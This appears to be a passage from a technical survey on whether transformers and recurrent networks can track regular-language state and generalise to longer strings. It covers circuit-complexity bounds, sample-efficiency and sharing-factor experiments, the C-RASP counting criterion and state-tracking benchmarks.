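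| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | fixed | EVEN PAIRS |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates | fixed | PARITY |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | grows as $\log n$ | SYM(5) |

Each class contains the one above it. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. PARITY is in TC⁰ because majority gates with some constant inputs can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to $n$. A few more layers of gates can then check whether the count is even. A one-layer transformer can use a similar table of counts.

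SYM(5) is complete for NC¹, meaning that a TC⁰ circuit for SYM(5) would yield one for every problem in NC¹. This follows from David Barrington's 1986 theorem, which shows how to turn circuits into sequences of reorderings. A particular reordering stands for "true", and leaving the items alone stands for "false". Applying reorderings $g$ and $h$, then undoing $g$ and then $h$, computes the AND of two inputs. If either input is false, its steps do nothing and the other input's steps cancel. If both are true and the order of $g$ and $h$ matters, some reordering remains.

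With five items, some choice of $g$ and $h$ gives a result that can serve as "true" in the next layer. Each layer multiplies the length of the sequence by at most four, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length.

Lu and colleagues combine this with Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier result that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and a precision of order $\log n$ bits. They prove in Theorem 4.4 that if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is some length at which no such transformer agent solves SYM(5). If such agents solved SYM(5) at every length, they would provide TC⁰ circuits for it, and the two classes would be equal.

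Unlike Theorem 4.6, this result covers greedy agents, because the last feedforward layer can include the step that selects the higher prediction. The result therefore applies to the verdicts themselves.

The required depth may grow slowly, because the shortcut that combines symbols in pairs needs only one more layer each time the string's length doubles.

Lu and colleagues also write that every regular language is either complete for NC¹ or in TC⁰, "more specifically" in AC⁰. This is right about TC⁰ but wrong about AC⁰. PARITY is a counterexample, because Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute it, as Hahn notes. The error doesn't affect either theorem, but it matters for interpreting the experiments. PARITY is in TC⁰, so Theorem 4.4 gives no reason for a transformer to fail on it.

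### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but Theorem 4.4 remains conditional until someone proves that they do. In August 2026, Yang, Veseli and colleagues still described the question as a 40-year-old open problem (*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*).

AI systems have since settled several other questions in complexity theory. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow highlights a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with logarithmic memory. Fortnow's accompanying list, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), does not include TC⁰ versus NC¹ among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

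Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal appears to have still been an open question in early December 2026. A proof that they are equal would remove the basis for Theorem 4.4. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that VP and VNP are different, but those classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and their separation doesn't settle the question about TC⁰ and NC¹.

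### What the arguments explain about the returns

Theorem 4.6 covers all three of Lu and colleagues' languages, so it can't explain why the transformer did so much better on EVEN PAIRS than on the other two. Dilution could plausibly explain why the transformer failed on longer EVEN PAIRS strings, since it has to pick out the first symbol from a growing number of others.

The difficulty of learning a sensitive function explains the results on PARITY better than any limit on what transformers can compute. Sensitivity explains less about SYM(5), because at length 25 SYM(5) is about as sensitive as MAJORITY, which transformers learn well and generalise well to longer strings. The circuit argument does distinguish SYM(5) from the other languages, and the transformer did worst on SYM(5).

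Neither theorem shows that a transformer must fail at length 30. Suppose an agent's prediction for "accept" is 1 on even strings and 0 on odd ones at length 25, and the gap between them then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The gap would still be 0.83 at length 30 and 0.44 at length 57, the length of the longest strings in the experiment. A greedy agent would earn a return of 1 at both lengths if nothing else went wrong.

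Theorem 4.4 guarantees only that failure occurs at some length, which may be enormous. For example, if the limit on width is $n^7$, a network for length 30 may have about 22 billion units. That is far more than the number of binary strings of that length, so the network could in principle use a lookup table. Hahn also notes that for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes on shorter strings. When returns fall just beyond length 25, the more likely causes are the network's small size and the solution that training found.

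## Whether training at one length helps at another

The state update for PARITY is the same at position 3 and at position 30, so a network learning it can learn from strings of every length. A rule tied to one length, such as a table of counts for strings of 25 symbols, helps less at other lengths. Researchers can therefore tell which kind of rule a network is learning from the amount of training data it needs, even without testing it on longer strings.

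Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was addition modulo $m$, which means finding the remainder after dividing the sum by $m$ (PARITY when $m = 2$). They tried nine values of $m$ up to 100 and maximum lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30. The other task was combining reorderings of five items.

Their transformer followed the GPT-2 design, with six layers of width 256. They compared it with a single-layer LSTM and a dense state-space model, a linear recurrent network that multiplies its hidden vector by a different full matrix for each symbol. Some tests also included a six-layer Mamba.

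### The smallest training set that works

For each task and network, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest number of different training strings that was enough:

$$N^* = \min\{N : \min_{\phi}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\phi; D_N) \le 0.0001\}$$

Here $D_N$ is a training set of $N$ strings, and $\phi$ runs over 15 attempts, one for each combination of three learning rates and five random seeds. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on strings that do not occur in training. A loss of 0.0001 means that the network typically assigns the right answer a probability of about 0.9999. A lookup table of training strings could not reach this loss. One success in 15 is enough, so $N^*$ describes the best attempt. "Not learned" means that all 15 attempts failed within 250,000 training steps, even with the largest training set.

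The networks learned from three kinds of supervision. For the numbers 2 1 0 3 4 and $m = 5$, the running totals are 2 3 3 1 0, and the formats are:

| Format | What the network must give |
|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 0, after reading all five numbers |
| Totals afterwards (chain of thought) | 2 3 3 1 0, after reading all five numbers |
| Aligned totals | each total as soon as it reads the corresponding number |

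With lengths spread evenly from 2 to the maximum, PARITY required this many strings:

| Maximum length | Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Outcome supervision | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| 10 | Totals afterwards | 198 | 692 | 511 |
| 10 | Aligned totals | 313 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | Outcome supervision | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| 20 | Totals afterwards | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
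| 20 | Aligned totals | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer did worst with outcome supervision, where it needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 binary strings of 2 to 10 symbols. In this format, the LSTM did not learn addition modulo 5 at a maximum length of 20, or addition modulo 20 even at length 5.

### The same totals in a different place

Totals written afterwards and aligned totals give a network the same labels, but their position greatly affects how many strings it needs. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed 1,700 strings with totals written afterwards and 2 million with aligned totals. The LSTM needed fewer strings with aligned totals, because totals written afterwards also require it to remember the input.

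A transformer that writes the running totals after the numbers can compute each one by adding the next number to the total it has just written. When the totals are aligned with the numbers, the model doesn't receive its earlier totals as input, so its six layers have to compute each total from the numbers alone.

Longer strings contain more running totals, so a network that learns one reusable update should need fewer of them. Multiplying the number of strings by their average length gives a rough count of labelled steps. For addition modulo 5, with each network in its better format:

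| Maximum length | LSTM strings | LSTM labelled steps | Transformer strings | Transformer labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 153 | 540 | 148 | 520 |
| 10 | 107 | 640 | 1,100 | 6,600 |
| 20 | 80 | 880 | 1,700 | 19,000 |
| 30 | 47 | 750 | 1,700 | 27,000 |

The LSTM needed between 500 and 900 labelled steps at every maximum length, as we would expect if each step counts as one more example of the same update. The number the transformer needed grew about fiftyfold.

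### Learning long strings from short ones

Ebrahimi and colleagues also filled training sets in order of length, using all available strings of one length before adding any of the next. The network still had to be right at every length up to the maximum. Comparing their results with the number of possible strings shows how little the transformer gained from the shorter ones. These are its requirements with totals afterwards, its best format:

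| Modulus | Maximum length | Possible strings below the maximum length | Needed, shortest first | Needed, lengths mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,020 | 824 | 198 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,572 | 1 million | 744 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,441,400 | 2.4 million | 1,100 |
| 10 | 5 | 11,100 | 11,000 | 427 |
| 50 | 5 | 6,377,500 | 6.4 million | 2,600 |

In the first row, validation takes up to a fifth of the strings at each length, which leaves about 816 shorter strings for training. In every row, the transformer succeeded only at about the point where the shorter strings ran out and the longest ones began to appear. It did not learn PARITY at length 20 from a million strings of up to 19 symbols, but it did from 744 strings of mixed lengths. Part of the reason may again be that training on shorter strings never adjusts the position vectors for the last places in the input.

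The recurrent networks learned PARITY from a few short strings, even with outcome supervision. For a maximum length of 30, the LSTM needed 16 strings and the dense state-space model needed 12. The shortest 16 binary strings in the training set have at most four symbols, so both networks learned a rule that worked at length 30 from strings no longer than four. The dense model also learned addition modulo 5 up to length 30 from 163 strings of at most four numbers. The LSTM was less consistent. For addition modulo 5 up to length 10, it needed 22,700 strings when they were taken in order of length, but only 707 when their lengths were mixed.

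### The sharing factor

To measure how far learning carries over between lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the cost of training a separate network for each length with the cost of training one network for all of them:

$$\kappa = \frac{N_2^* + N_3^* + \dots + N_L^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

They call $\kappa$ the sharing factor. It is well above 1 if training on strings of one length helps with others, and about 1 if the network has to learn each length from scratch. If it is below 1, training one network on mixed lengths needs more data than training a separate network for each length.

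The transformer with totals afterwards needed 33 strings to learn addition modulo 5 at length 5 alone and 30 at length 10 alone. If each of the nine lengths from 2 to 10 takes about 32 strings, separate networks need about 290. A single network needed 1,100 for all nine lengths. Dividing 290 by 1,100 gives a factor of about 0.26, close to the 0.28 that Ebrahimi and colleagues report. With aligned totals, the LSTM needed 95 strings at length 5 alone, 70 at length 10 alone and 107 for all nine lengths.

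For the reorderings of five items, with lengths up to 10, the sharing factors were:

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | 1.34 | 298.38 | 42.97 |
| Totals afterwards | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Aligned totals | 0.78 | 4.55 | 8.76 |

With outcome supervision and aligned totals, Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer did, but far less than the other two recurrent networks. When the totals came afterwards, it too did better when trained separately for each length. Transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which represent positions differently from GPT-2, showed a similar pattern to the main transformer.

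The LSTM's factor of 298 is large partly because long strings are hard to learn on their own. With outcome supervision, the dense state-space model needed 10.9 million strings to learn addition modulo 5 at length 20 alone, but 1,100 to learn it at all lengths up to 30 together. It evidently learned the update from the short strings and could then apply it to the long ones.

Success on strings longer than those in training correlated with high sharing factors, and failure with factors of 1 or less. This held even when the same architecture was trained on different formats. The LSTM and the dense state-space model succeeded on longer strings after training with aligned totals, but scored close to zero on them after training with totals afterwards. The dense model also scored close to zero on longer strings after learning addition modulo 5 from final answers at a single length.

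Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. Their measurements are the most direct evidence for this, but the sharing factor compares amounts of data and does not show how a network computes its answers. All lengths could still share parts of the solution, such as the addition table.

Other parts plausibly would not carry over. If attention averages the symbols, a share of 0.6 means three 1s in a string of five but six in a string of ten, so the same average requires opposite PARITY answers. If the totals are written after the string, the next number to add is about five places back for a string of five and ten places back for a string of ten. A network that learns these distances one by one will have to learn a new distance for each length.

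### Depth and the length a transformer can fit

If a transformer composes symbols in pairs, the longest string it can handle should double with each extra layer. Hu, Liu and Jin tested this in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) using hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes and produces an observation at each step. These models are like partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) without actions.

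They trained transformers with one to seven layers and a single-layer recurrent network, in most cases on 5 million sequences of 120 steps. In most tasks, the model had to give the probability of each hidden state after every observation, and training supplied the correct probabilities at every step. They then recorded the fit length, the longest length at which the error stayed below 0.05 or 0.1.

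The recurrent network fitted all 120 steps in every task. The transformers' results depended on the type of model:

| Type of model | What determines the answer | Transformer's fit length |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | mostly the last few observations | long, even with few layers |
| Five-state automaton, state given at every step | the whole history | at least doubles with each layer |
| The same kind of automaton, state rarely shown | the whole history | fails even on short sequences |

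Each symbol in the automaton moves the five states round a different cycle. Such cycles can almost always produce the 60 reorderings that keep SYM(5) from breaking down into counters, so this task is close to SYM(5). Hu and colleagues prove that Liu and colleagues' tree of combinations also works for any deterministic model of this kind, so seven layers are enough for 120 steps.

In the version where the state is rarely shown, the network only has to predict the next observation. Nearly all observations are random, unpredictable symbols. At each step there is a 1 in 120 chance of a signal, and the observation after the signal is the state. The network therefore gets useful feedback about once every 120 steps. No transformer with up to seven layers learned this task, but the recurrent network did.

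These failures do not look like memorising, because a network that had memorised its training sequences would have a low training loss. In a related task, where each symbol multiplies a vector by a matrix, the five-layer transformer finished with a loss of about 0.11 on its training data, compared with 0.000002 for the recurrent network.

Relying on depth to handle longer strings may also have a drawback. Mozer and colleagues point out that the state representation becomes harder for the network to use as it moves into deeper layers.

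### Reward at the end of an episode

An agent that receives its reward only at the end of an episode is learning from outcome supervision. Lu and colleagues' agents learned this way, but the verdict on a SYM(5) string showed only whether the final state was 0, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks were trained on the exact final state. For PARITY, the verdict is equivalent to the final state.

This offers a second explanation for the transformer's low returns, besides architecture alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried a two-layer transformer, closer in size to Lu and colleagues' agent. With outcome supervision, it did not learn PARITY at a maximum length of 20. An LSTM of width 256 needed 67 strings to learn it at that length and 109 at a maximum length of 30, far fewer than the 40,000 episodes in Lu and colleagues' published command. We would therefore expect the transformer to have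 trouble with PARITY at length 25 even without reinforcement learning.

The LSTM learned from the same final answers, so sparse feedback alone can't explain the transformer's difficulty. The transformer's architecture makes it depend much more on intermediate feedback. Hu and colleagues' results on automaton tasks suggest the same, since the transformers learned only when they received the state at every step, while the recurrent network learned without it.

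An experiment could separate the effect of sparse feedback from that of the architecture by changing only the reward. Researchers could train some transformers and LSTMs with a reward for the final verdict alone, as Lu and colleagues did, and others with a reward for every correct verdict on the string so far. If the more frequent reward made the transformer's final verdicts about as accurate as the LSTM's at length 25, sparse feedback would be the main cause of the gap. If the gap remained, the architecture would be the more likely cause. Training a further group of agents on 25 times as many episodes, with a reward only at the end of each, would show whether the timing of the feedback matters or just the amount. For SYM(5), the reward should be for naming the state, because even a verdict at every symbol does not distinguish four of the five states from one another.

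The supervised results suggest that more frequent feedback would help the transformer on PARITY, though perhaps not enough. With aligned totals, the two-layer transformer needed 5,200 strings when the maximum length was 20 and 363,800 when it was 30, so 40,000 episodes may or may not be enough at a maximum length of 25.

The opposite comparison, with the same supervision and different architectures, already exists outside reinforcement learning. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained networks to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final arrangement as a label. One network was an ordinary seven-layer transformer. The other applied a single transformer layer repeatedly, once for each swap in the sequence, and used about the same amount of computation on the training lengths. The table gives the share of sequences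 for which each network placed all five balls correctly:

| Swaps | Seven-layer transformer | Repeated layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 (training range) | 100% | 100% |
| 11–19 | 28.1% | 90.6% |
| 20–40 | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The ordinary transformer learned the training lengths perfectly without seeing any intermediate arrangement. It trained on 12.8 million examples, many more than Lu and colleagues' agent had, starting with sequences of two swaps and gradually adding longer ones. A transformer can therefore learn the lengths it trains on from outcome supervision alone, even when order matters. The two networks differed only in architecture, so that must explain the difference in their results beyond those lengths.

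Repeating a layer was not enough by itself. Jung and colleagues obtained the 90.6% without position vectors and with a single token for each swap. When they added standard position vectors, the score fell to 18.0%, below the ordinary transformer's score without position vectors.

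## Which regular languages transformers carry over to longer strings

Transformers generalise to longer strings in some regular languages. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) compared transformers with LSTMs on a collection of regular languages. The LSTMs did well on almost all of them, while the transformers generalised on some and failed on others, including PARITY. Similarly, Delétang and colleagues' transformer did well on long EVEN PAIRS strings but was near chance on PARITY.

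For several years, nobody could reliably predict whether transformers would carry a given regular language over to longer strings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion that predicts this much better than circuit classes do. The criterion is whether the language has a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting.

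### Programs that count

At each position of a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far meet a condition it has already defined. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It cannot divide, take a remainder or read from one particular earlier position. The counting corresponds to an attention head spreading its weight evenly.

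The language $(ab)^*$ contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. One program for it keeps two numbers:

$$D = \#[a] - \#[b], \qquad B = \#[D < 0 \text{ or } D > 1]$$

$D$ is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. $B$ counts the positions at which $D$ has been anything other than 0 or 1. The program accepts if both numbers are 0 at the end. On abba, it computes:

| Symbol | $D$ | $B$ |
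|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 |

The string has as many a's as b's, but the program rejects it because $B$ records an error earlier in the string. None of this depends on the string's length.

A program for PARITY could count the 1s and compare the total with a list of constants, but this works only up to the largest constant in the list. Huang and colleagues prove that no other program avoids this limit.

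They also define an extended version of C-RASP, in which a program can test whether a position falls in a repeating pattern, such as every second place, and can check the position a fixed distance back. The first test helps with $(aa)^*$, the strings of a's with even length, because the program only needs to test whether the last position is even. Even the extended version has no program for PARITY.

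### What Huang and colleagues prove

Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner considers all transformers that can read up to $n$ symbols and give the right output for every string of up to $n/2$ symbols, and chooses one that is almost as simple as possible. A transformer is simpler if it has fewer layers and heads, lower numerical precision and smaller weights. The measure also penalises attention that depends on position alone and spans long distances.

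If a language has a C-RASP program, there is some length $N_0$ such that, for every $n > N_0$, the transformer the learner chooses after fitting strings of up to $n/2$ symbols is correct on all strings of up to $n$ symbols. The proof uses the fact that a C-RASP program gives the learner a solution whose complexity stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the learner only ever chooses among finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so sufficiently long training strings rule them all out.

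Unlike real training, the theorem assumes a learner that sees every string of length up to $n/2$ and finds the simplest solution without gradient descent. There are already 67 million binary strings of up to 25 symbols. The theorem also assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length, which is also how Chiang and Cholak countered dilution. It gives no value for $N_0$, and it doesn't show that a transformer must fail on strings twice as long as those in training when the language has no program.

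Huang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on 17 regular languages from the 2020 study. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none, even with position tests. They trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if the output was right at every step. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four.

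### A test for any regular language

Each language had needed its own program, or its own proof that none exists. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues showed that a regular language has a C-RASP program without position tests exactly when a cascade of bracket checkers can recognise it. Each checker recognises a bracket language of limited depth. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, $(ab)^*$ contains the correctly matched strings of depth one, and allowing one more level of nesting gives depth two. The cascade is like that of Krohn and Rhodes, but with bracket checkers in place of the usual components.

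They also give a procedure that decides whether a program exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, the set of different effects that strings can have on the states of the smallest automaton. For SYM(5), that automaton has five states, but strings can have 120 different effects on them. A second version runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton itself.

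The idea behind the procedure can be explained with loops. Suppose a program keeps a running total, like $D$ above, that changes each time the automaton goes round a certain loop. If we put enough copies of the loop at the start of the string, the total passes every constant in the program, and comparisons that use it stop changing. Only totals that come back to the same value after every loop remain useful. Such a total has a fixed value in each state, which we can call the state's height, and each symbol $\sigma$ changes the height by a fixed step $E$:

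$$V(\delta(q, \sigma)) = V(q) + E(\sigma)$$

This must hold for every state $q$ in a part of the automaton where each state can reach every other. Counting is enough to distinguish two states with different heights.

In $(ab)^*$, a step of +1 for a and −1 for b gives the two live states heights 0 and 1. PARITY has no such solution, because a 1 leads from "even" to "odd" and a second 1 leads back. The step for 1 must therefore satisfy $2E(1) = 0$, so it is zero and both states have the same height. SYM(5) fails for a similar reason, since five 0s return to the starting state and a 1 maps state 4 to itself, which forces the steps for both symbols to be zero.

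If the heights separate only some of the states, the procedure repeats. A symbol can now have a different step at each height, which may separate more states. The procedure stops when it has separated all of them or when another round separates no more.

### Two languages that look alike

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with $(ab+bbaa)^*$, whose strings consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and $(ab+aabb)^*$, which uses the blocks ab and aabb instead. Transformers generalised to longer strings in the first language but not in the second.

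With +1 for a and −1 for b, the heights in both languages depend on how much of the current block the automaton has read:

| Language | Part of block read | Height | Symbols that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab+bbaa)^*$ | nothing | 0 | a or b |
| | a | 1 | b |
| | b | −1 | b |
| | bb | −2 | a |
| | bba | −1 | a |
| $(ab+aabb)^*$ | nothing | 0 | a |
| | a | 1 | a or b |
| | aa | 2 | b |
| | aab | 1 | b |

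Each language has one pair of states with equal heights. In the first language these are "b" and "bba", both at −1. The program can tell them apart with a second count, the number of times a b has brought the height to −1 minus the number of times an a has. This count is 1 after "b", 0 after "bba", and 0 again when the block is complete.

In the second language the pair is "a" and "aab", both at height 1. The same trick fails here. It would count how often an a has brought the height to 1 and subtract how often a b has done so, but every completed ab adds one to the total and nothing takes it away, so the total eventually passes any fixed constant. No other count works either, because the next b completes a block from both states and leads to the same state. The step for that b is the same in both cases, so the two heights must be equal, and repeating the procedure never changes this.

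Loops that cancel out are just as necessary. In $(ab+bba)^*$, which is also outside C-RASP, the block ab requires $E(a) + E(b) = 0$ and the block bba requires $E(a) + 2E(b) = 0$, where $E$ gives the step for each letter. Both steps are therefore zero, so the first round separates nothing.

The result for $(ab+aabb)^*$ depends on programs having no position information. A program that can look one place back can recognise this language by rejecting any a that comes directly after a b at height 1. Yang and colleagues' characterisation doesn't cover such programs, and they leave position information to future work.

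EVEN PAIRS also depends on looking back. A program can identify the first symbol because only at that position is the count of all symbols one. But in Lu and colleagues' task, the agent gives its verdict at the end marker, so it has to look one place back to find the last symbol. EVEN PAIRS has a program only when programs can do this. Of the three languages in their experiment, the transformer learned EVEN PAIRS best.

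### The experiment with 125 languages

Yang and colleagues tested their characterisation on 125 regular languages, some from earlier studies and the rest generated from random regular expressions. For each language, they trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, holding back a fifth for testing, and then tested the transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols. The task was to predict the automaton's state after every symbol.

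They removed the position vectors, as the theory requires. They also put a separator after every symbol and asked for the state only at the separators. Otherwise the network could have based its answer on the symbol directly in front of it, which in some languages determines the state.

Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but fell quickly on the others, usually soon after length 50. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern. It also held for 50 more complicated languages, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

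For these results, Yang and colleagues tried many combinations of network size and learning rate and kept the one with the best accuracy on the longest test strings. They then trained networks with those settings from up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. A typical training run might do worse on the languages that have programs. The selection makes the failures on the languages without programs more convincing, because even the best networks did not generalise.

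A transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols can track the state of many automata over strings ten times as long. The claim that transformers cannot handle regular languages is therefore too strong.

An earlier study by Li and Cotterell was less favourable. According to Yang and colleagues, it suggested that transformers consistently fail outside a smaller class, in which the automaton never returns to a state after leaving it, and which excludes even $(ab)^*$. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three of the languages on which the two predictions differ. Li and Cotterell also trained their networks to accept or reject whole strings, whereas Yang and colleagues' networks received the correct state after every symbol. Lu and colleagues' agents learned from a single verdict per string, so the more favourable results may not carry over to them.

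### Remembering one bit

A flip-flop, the memory unit of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade, holds the last value written to it. A one-bit flip-flop has only two states, but it has no C-RASP program. Writing a 0 to it leads to the same state whichever state it was in, so the two states must have the same height, like "a" and "aab" above.

The automaton for $(ab+aabb)^*$ contains a flip-flop. From either state "a" or state "aab", the string ba leads to "a" and the string baab leads to "aab", so the two strings act like "write 0" and "write 1".

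Counting fails on a flip-flop because the order of the writes matters. Writing 0 and then 1 produces the same counts as writing 1 and then 0, but leaves a different value in memory. Looking a fixed distance back doesn't help if any number of irrelevant symbols can follow the last write. Huang and colleagues prove that both methods fail for the language $\Sigma^*be^*$ over the symbols a, b and e, in which the last symbol other than e must be a b. This language has no program even with position tests, and it was one of the four languages on which their transformers failed.

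*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) measured how transformers handle such a memory. Each string is a series of instructions (write, read or ignore), each followed by a bit. The bit after a read must match the one most recently written, so "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid. The transformers trained on strings of 512 symbols, in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% were "read" and 10% were "write".

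The transformers could appear perfect on new strings of the same kind. But when Liu and colleagues changed the share of "ignore" instructions to 98% or 10%, the transformers made occasional errors in both cases. The error rate varied between training runs and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had trained on a twentieth as many strings.

All of these strings had the same length, so they differed mainly in the distance back to the last write. In the training distribution, the chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. With 98% "ignore" instructions, it is 37%. A transformer can therefore learn a rule that almost never fails in training but is wrong for long gaps. Strings with few "ignore" instructions cause a different problem. Many writes lie close together, and attention has to pick the latest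 one when they look alike except for their position.

Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can represent the correct solution, so training is at least part of the problem. Their best remedy, which pushes attention onto fewer positions, reduced errors by about a factor of ten but never to zero. When prompted with examples, language models with around 10 billion weights could follow the rule, but they made rare errors that became more frequent as the sequence grew.

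The flip-flop and PARITY show how little the number of states says about difficulty for a transformer:

| Language | States in smallest automaton | C-RASP program without position tests |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 2 | no |
| $\Sigma^*be^*$ (flip-flop) | 2 | no |
| $(ab)^*$ | 3 | yes |
| SYM(5) | 5 | no |
| $(ab+aabb)^*$ | 5 | no |
| $(ab+bbaa)^*$ | 6 | yes |
| Matched brackets up to depth 50 | 52 | yes |

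The state counts include a rejecting state where the automaton needs one. A recurrent network that learns a state update has fewer cases to learn when there are fewer states. A transformer that relies on counting can handle 52 states easily if each corresponds to a different value of one running total.

### How long the training strings must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't give that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length in general. Even if we know a maximum size for the right program, the training strings must be long enough to distinguish it from every other program up to that size that defines a different language. If we could calculate that length, we could decide whether any two programs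 define the same language by comparing them on all strings up to it. But a C-RASP program can encode equations between whole numbers, including multiplication, so that it accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution. No algorithm can decide for all such equations whether a solution exists, so none can calculate the length. The proof works even for programs with only two levels of counting.

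The situation is better if programs may add counts but not subtract them. Programs restricted in this way match transformers that use fixed numerical precision throughout. For these programs, strings of length exponential in the program's size are always enough and sometimes necessary.

The negative result covers all C-RASP programs, most of which do not define regular languages. If a learner considered only automata, the problem would nearly disappear, because two automata that have at most $n$ states each and recognise different languages always differ on some string of fewer than $2n$ symbols. Strings of up to three symbols would be enough to tell PARITY from every other language with a two-state automaton. Transformers have difficulty because so many other counting rules also fit the short strings.

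Training length also helps to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP criterion, examined in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The language is PARITY with one added rule, that every string with more than 50 1s is rejected. It has a C-RASP program that lists the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), which is the one-layer shortcut's table of counts written as a program. By the criterion, transformers should therefore generalise on this language, but they don't. For strings of up to 50 symbols it is identical to PARITY, so the experiments that trained transformers on PARITY at those lengths were also experiments on this language.

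Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the program. They prove that, for programs that only add counts and for programs with a single level of counting, the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size. The best earlier bound was doubly exponential. They improve on it by describing strings in compressed form, such as "a repeated 1,000 times". If two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description of this kind, and there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings.

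The program for capped PARITY grows in proportion to the cap $k$, so the bound on training strings is exponential in $k$. A program that only checks whether a string has more than $k$ 1s needs a single comparison. Its size grows with the number of digits in $k$, so the bound is polynomial in $k$. In the experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on this simpler check but failed on capped PARITY at moderate values of $k$. The results differ in the direction the bounds suggest, but an upper bound doesn't prove that capped PARITY needs exponentially many strings. Transformers also learn $(ab)^*$ easily, although the bound does not cover that language, whose program subtracts counts and uses two levels.

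The prediction therefore depends only partly on whether a program exists. In practice, a language whose program is long and lists many separate cases can be as hard to learn as a language with no program.

### Tests with up to 64,000 assignments

Results for transformers on much longer inputs are less encouraging in StateBench, the November 2026 benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Besides overwriting, addition and swapping, StateBench has an easier task in which each variable is given a value only once. This write-once task is within C-RASP, and overwriting is a flip-flop with several variables.

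Transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 assignments learned the write-once and overwriting tasks at those lengths. Models without position vectors began to fail just beyond 256 assignments. Models with rotary position embeddings, a common method that encodes the distance between positions, did not begin to fail until about ten times the training length. Neither type fully learned the swap task, even at the training lengths.

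The failures on the write-once task go against the simplest reading of the C-RASP criterion, but they don't contradict the theorem, which applies only above an unknown training length and assumes attention scores that grow with the length of the input. The test was also harder than the one with 125 languages, because its sequences were up to 250 times as long as the training sequences and contained several variables. Without scaled attention scores, dilution could plausibly cause errors at such lengths even when the task has a short program.

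Language models trained on ordinary text had to choose among five final states, so guessing would score 20%. Olmo-3-Hybrid and Olmo-3, a transformer of the same size, did well on the write-once task, but reached only about 90% on overwriting and dropped further on long inputs. A transformer with 275 million weights fell to chance even on the write-once task when the input was longer than the texts in its main training phase. All of these models scored at chance on swaps.

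For such models, a problem's format can matter as much as its structure. The benchmark presents each problem in six formats, including code and a spreadsheet, and these scores are for each model's best format. Some small models were almost perfect on the write-once task in one format and near chance when the same assignments appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. A low score in a single format is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track the state.

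The four commercial models handled overwriting well, even though overwriting has no C-RASP program. C-RASP describes what a transformer trained on short examples of a task learns to compute in one pass. It predicts less about a large model that has seen many related tasks and may be able to write out intermediate steps before answering.

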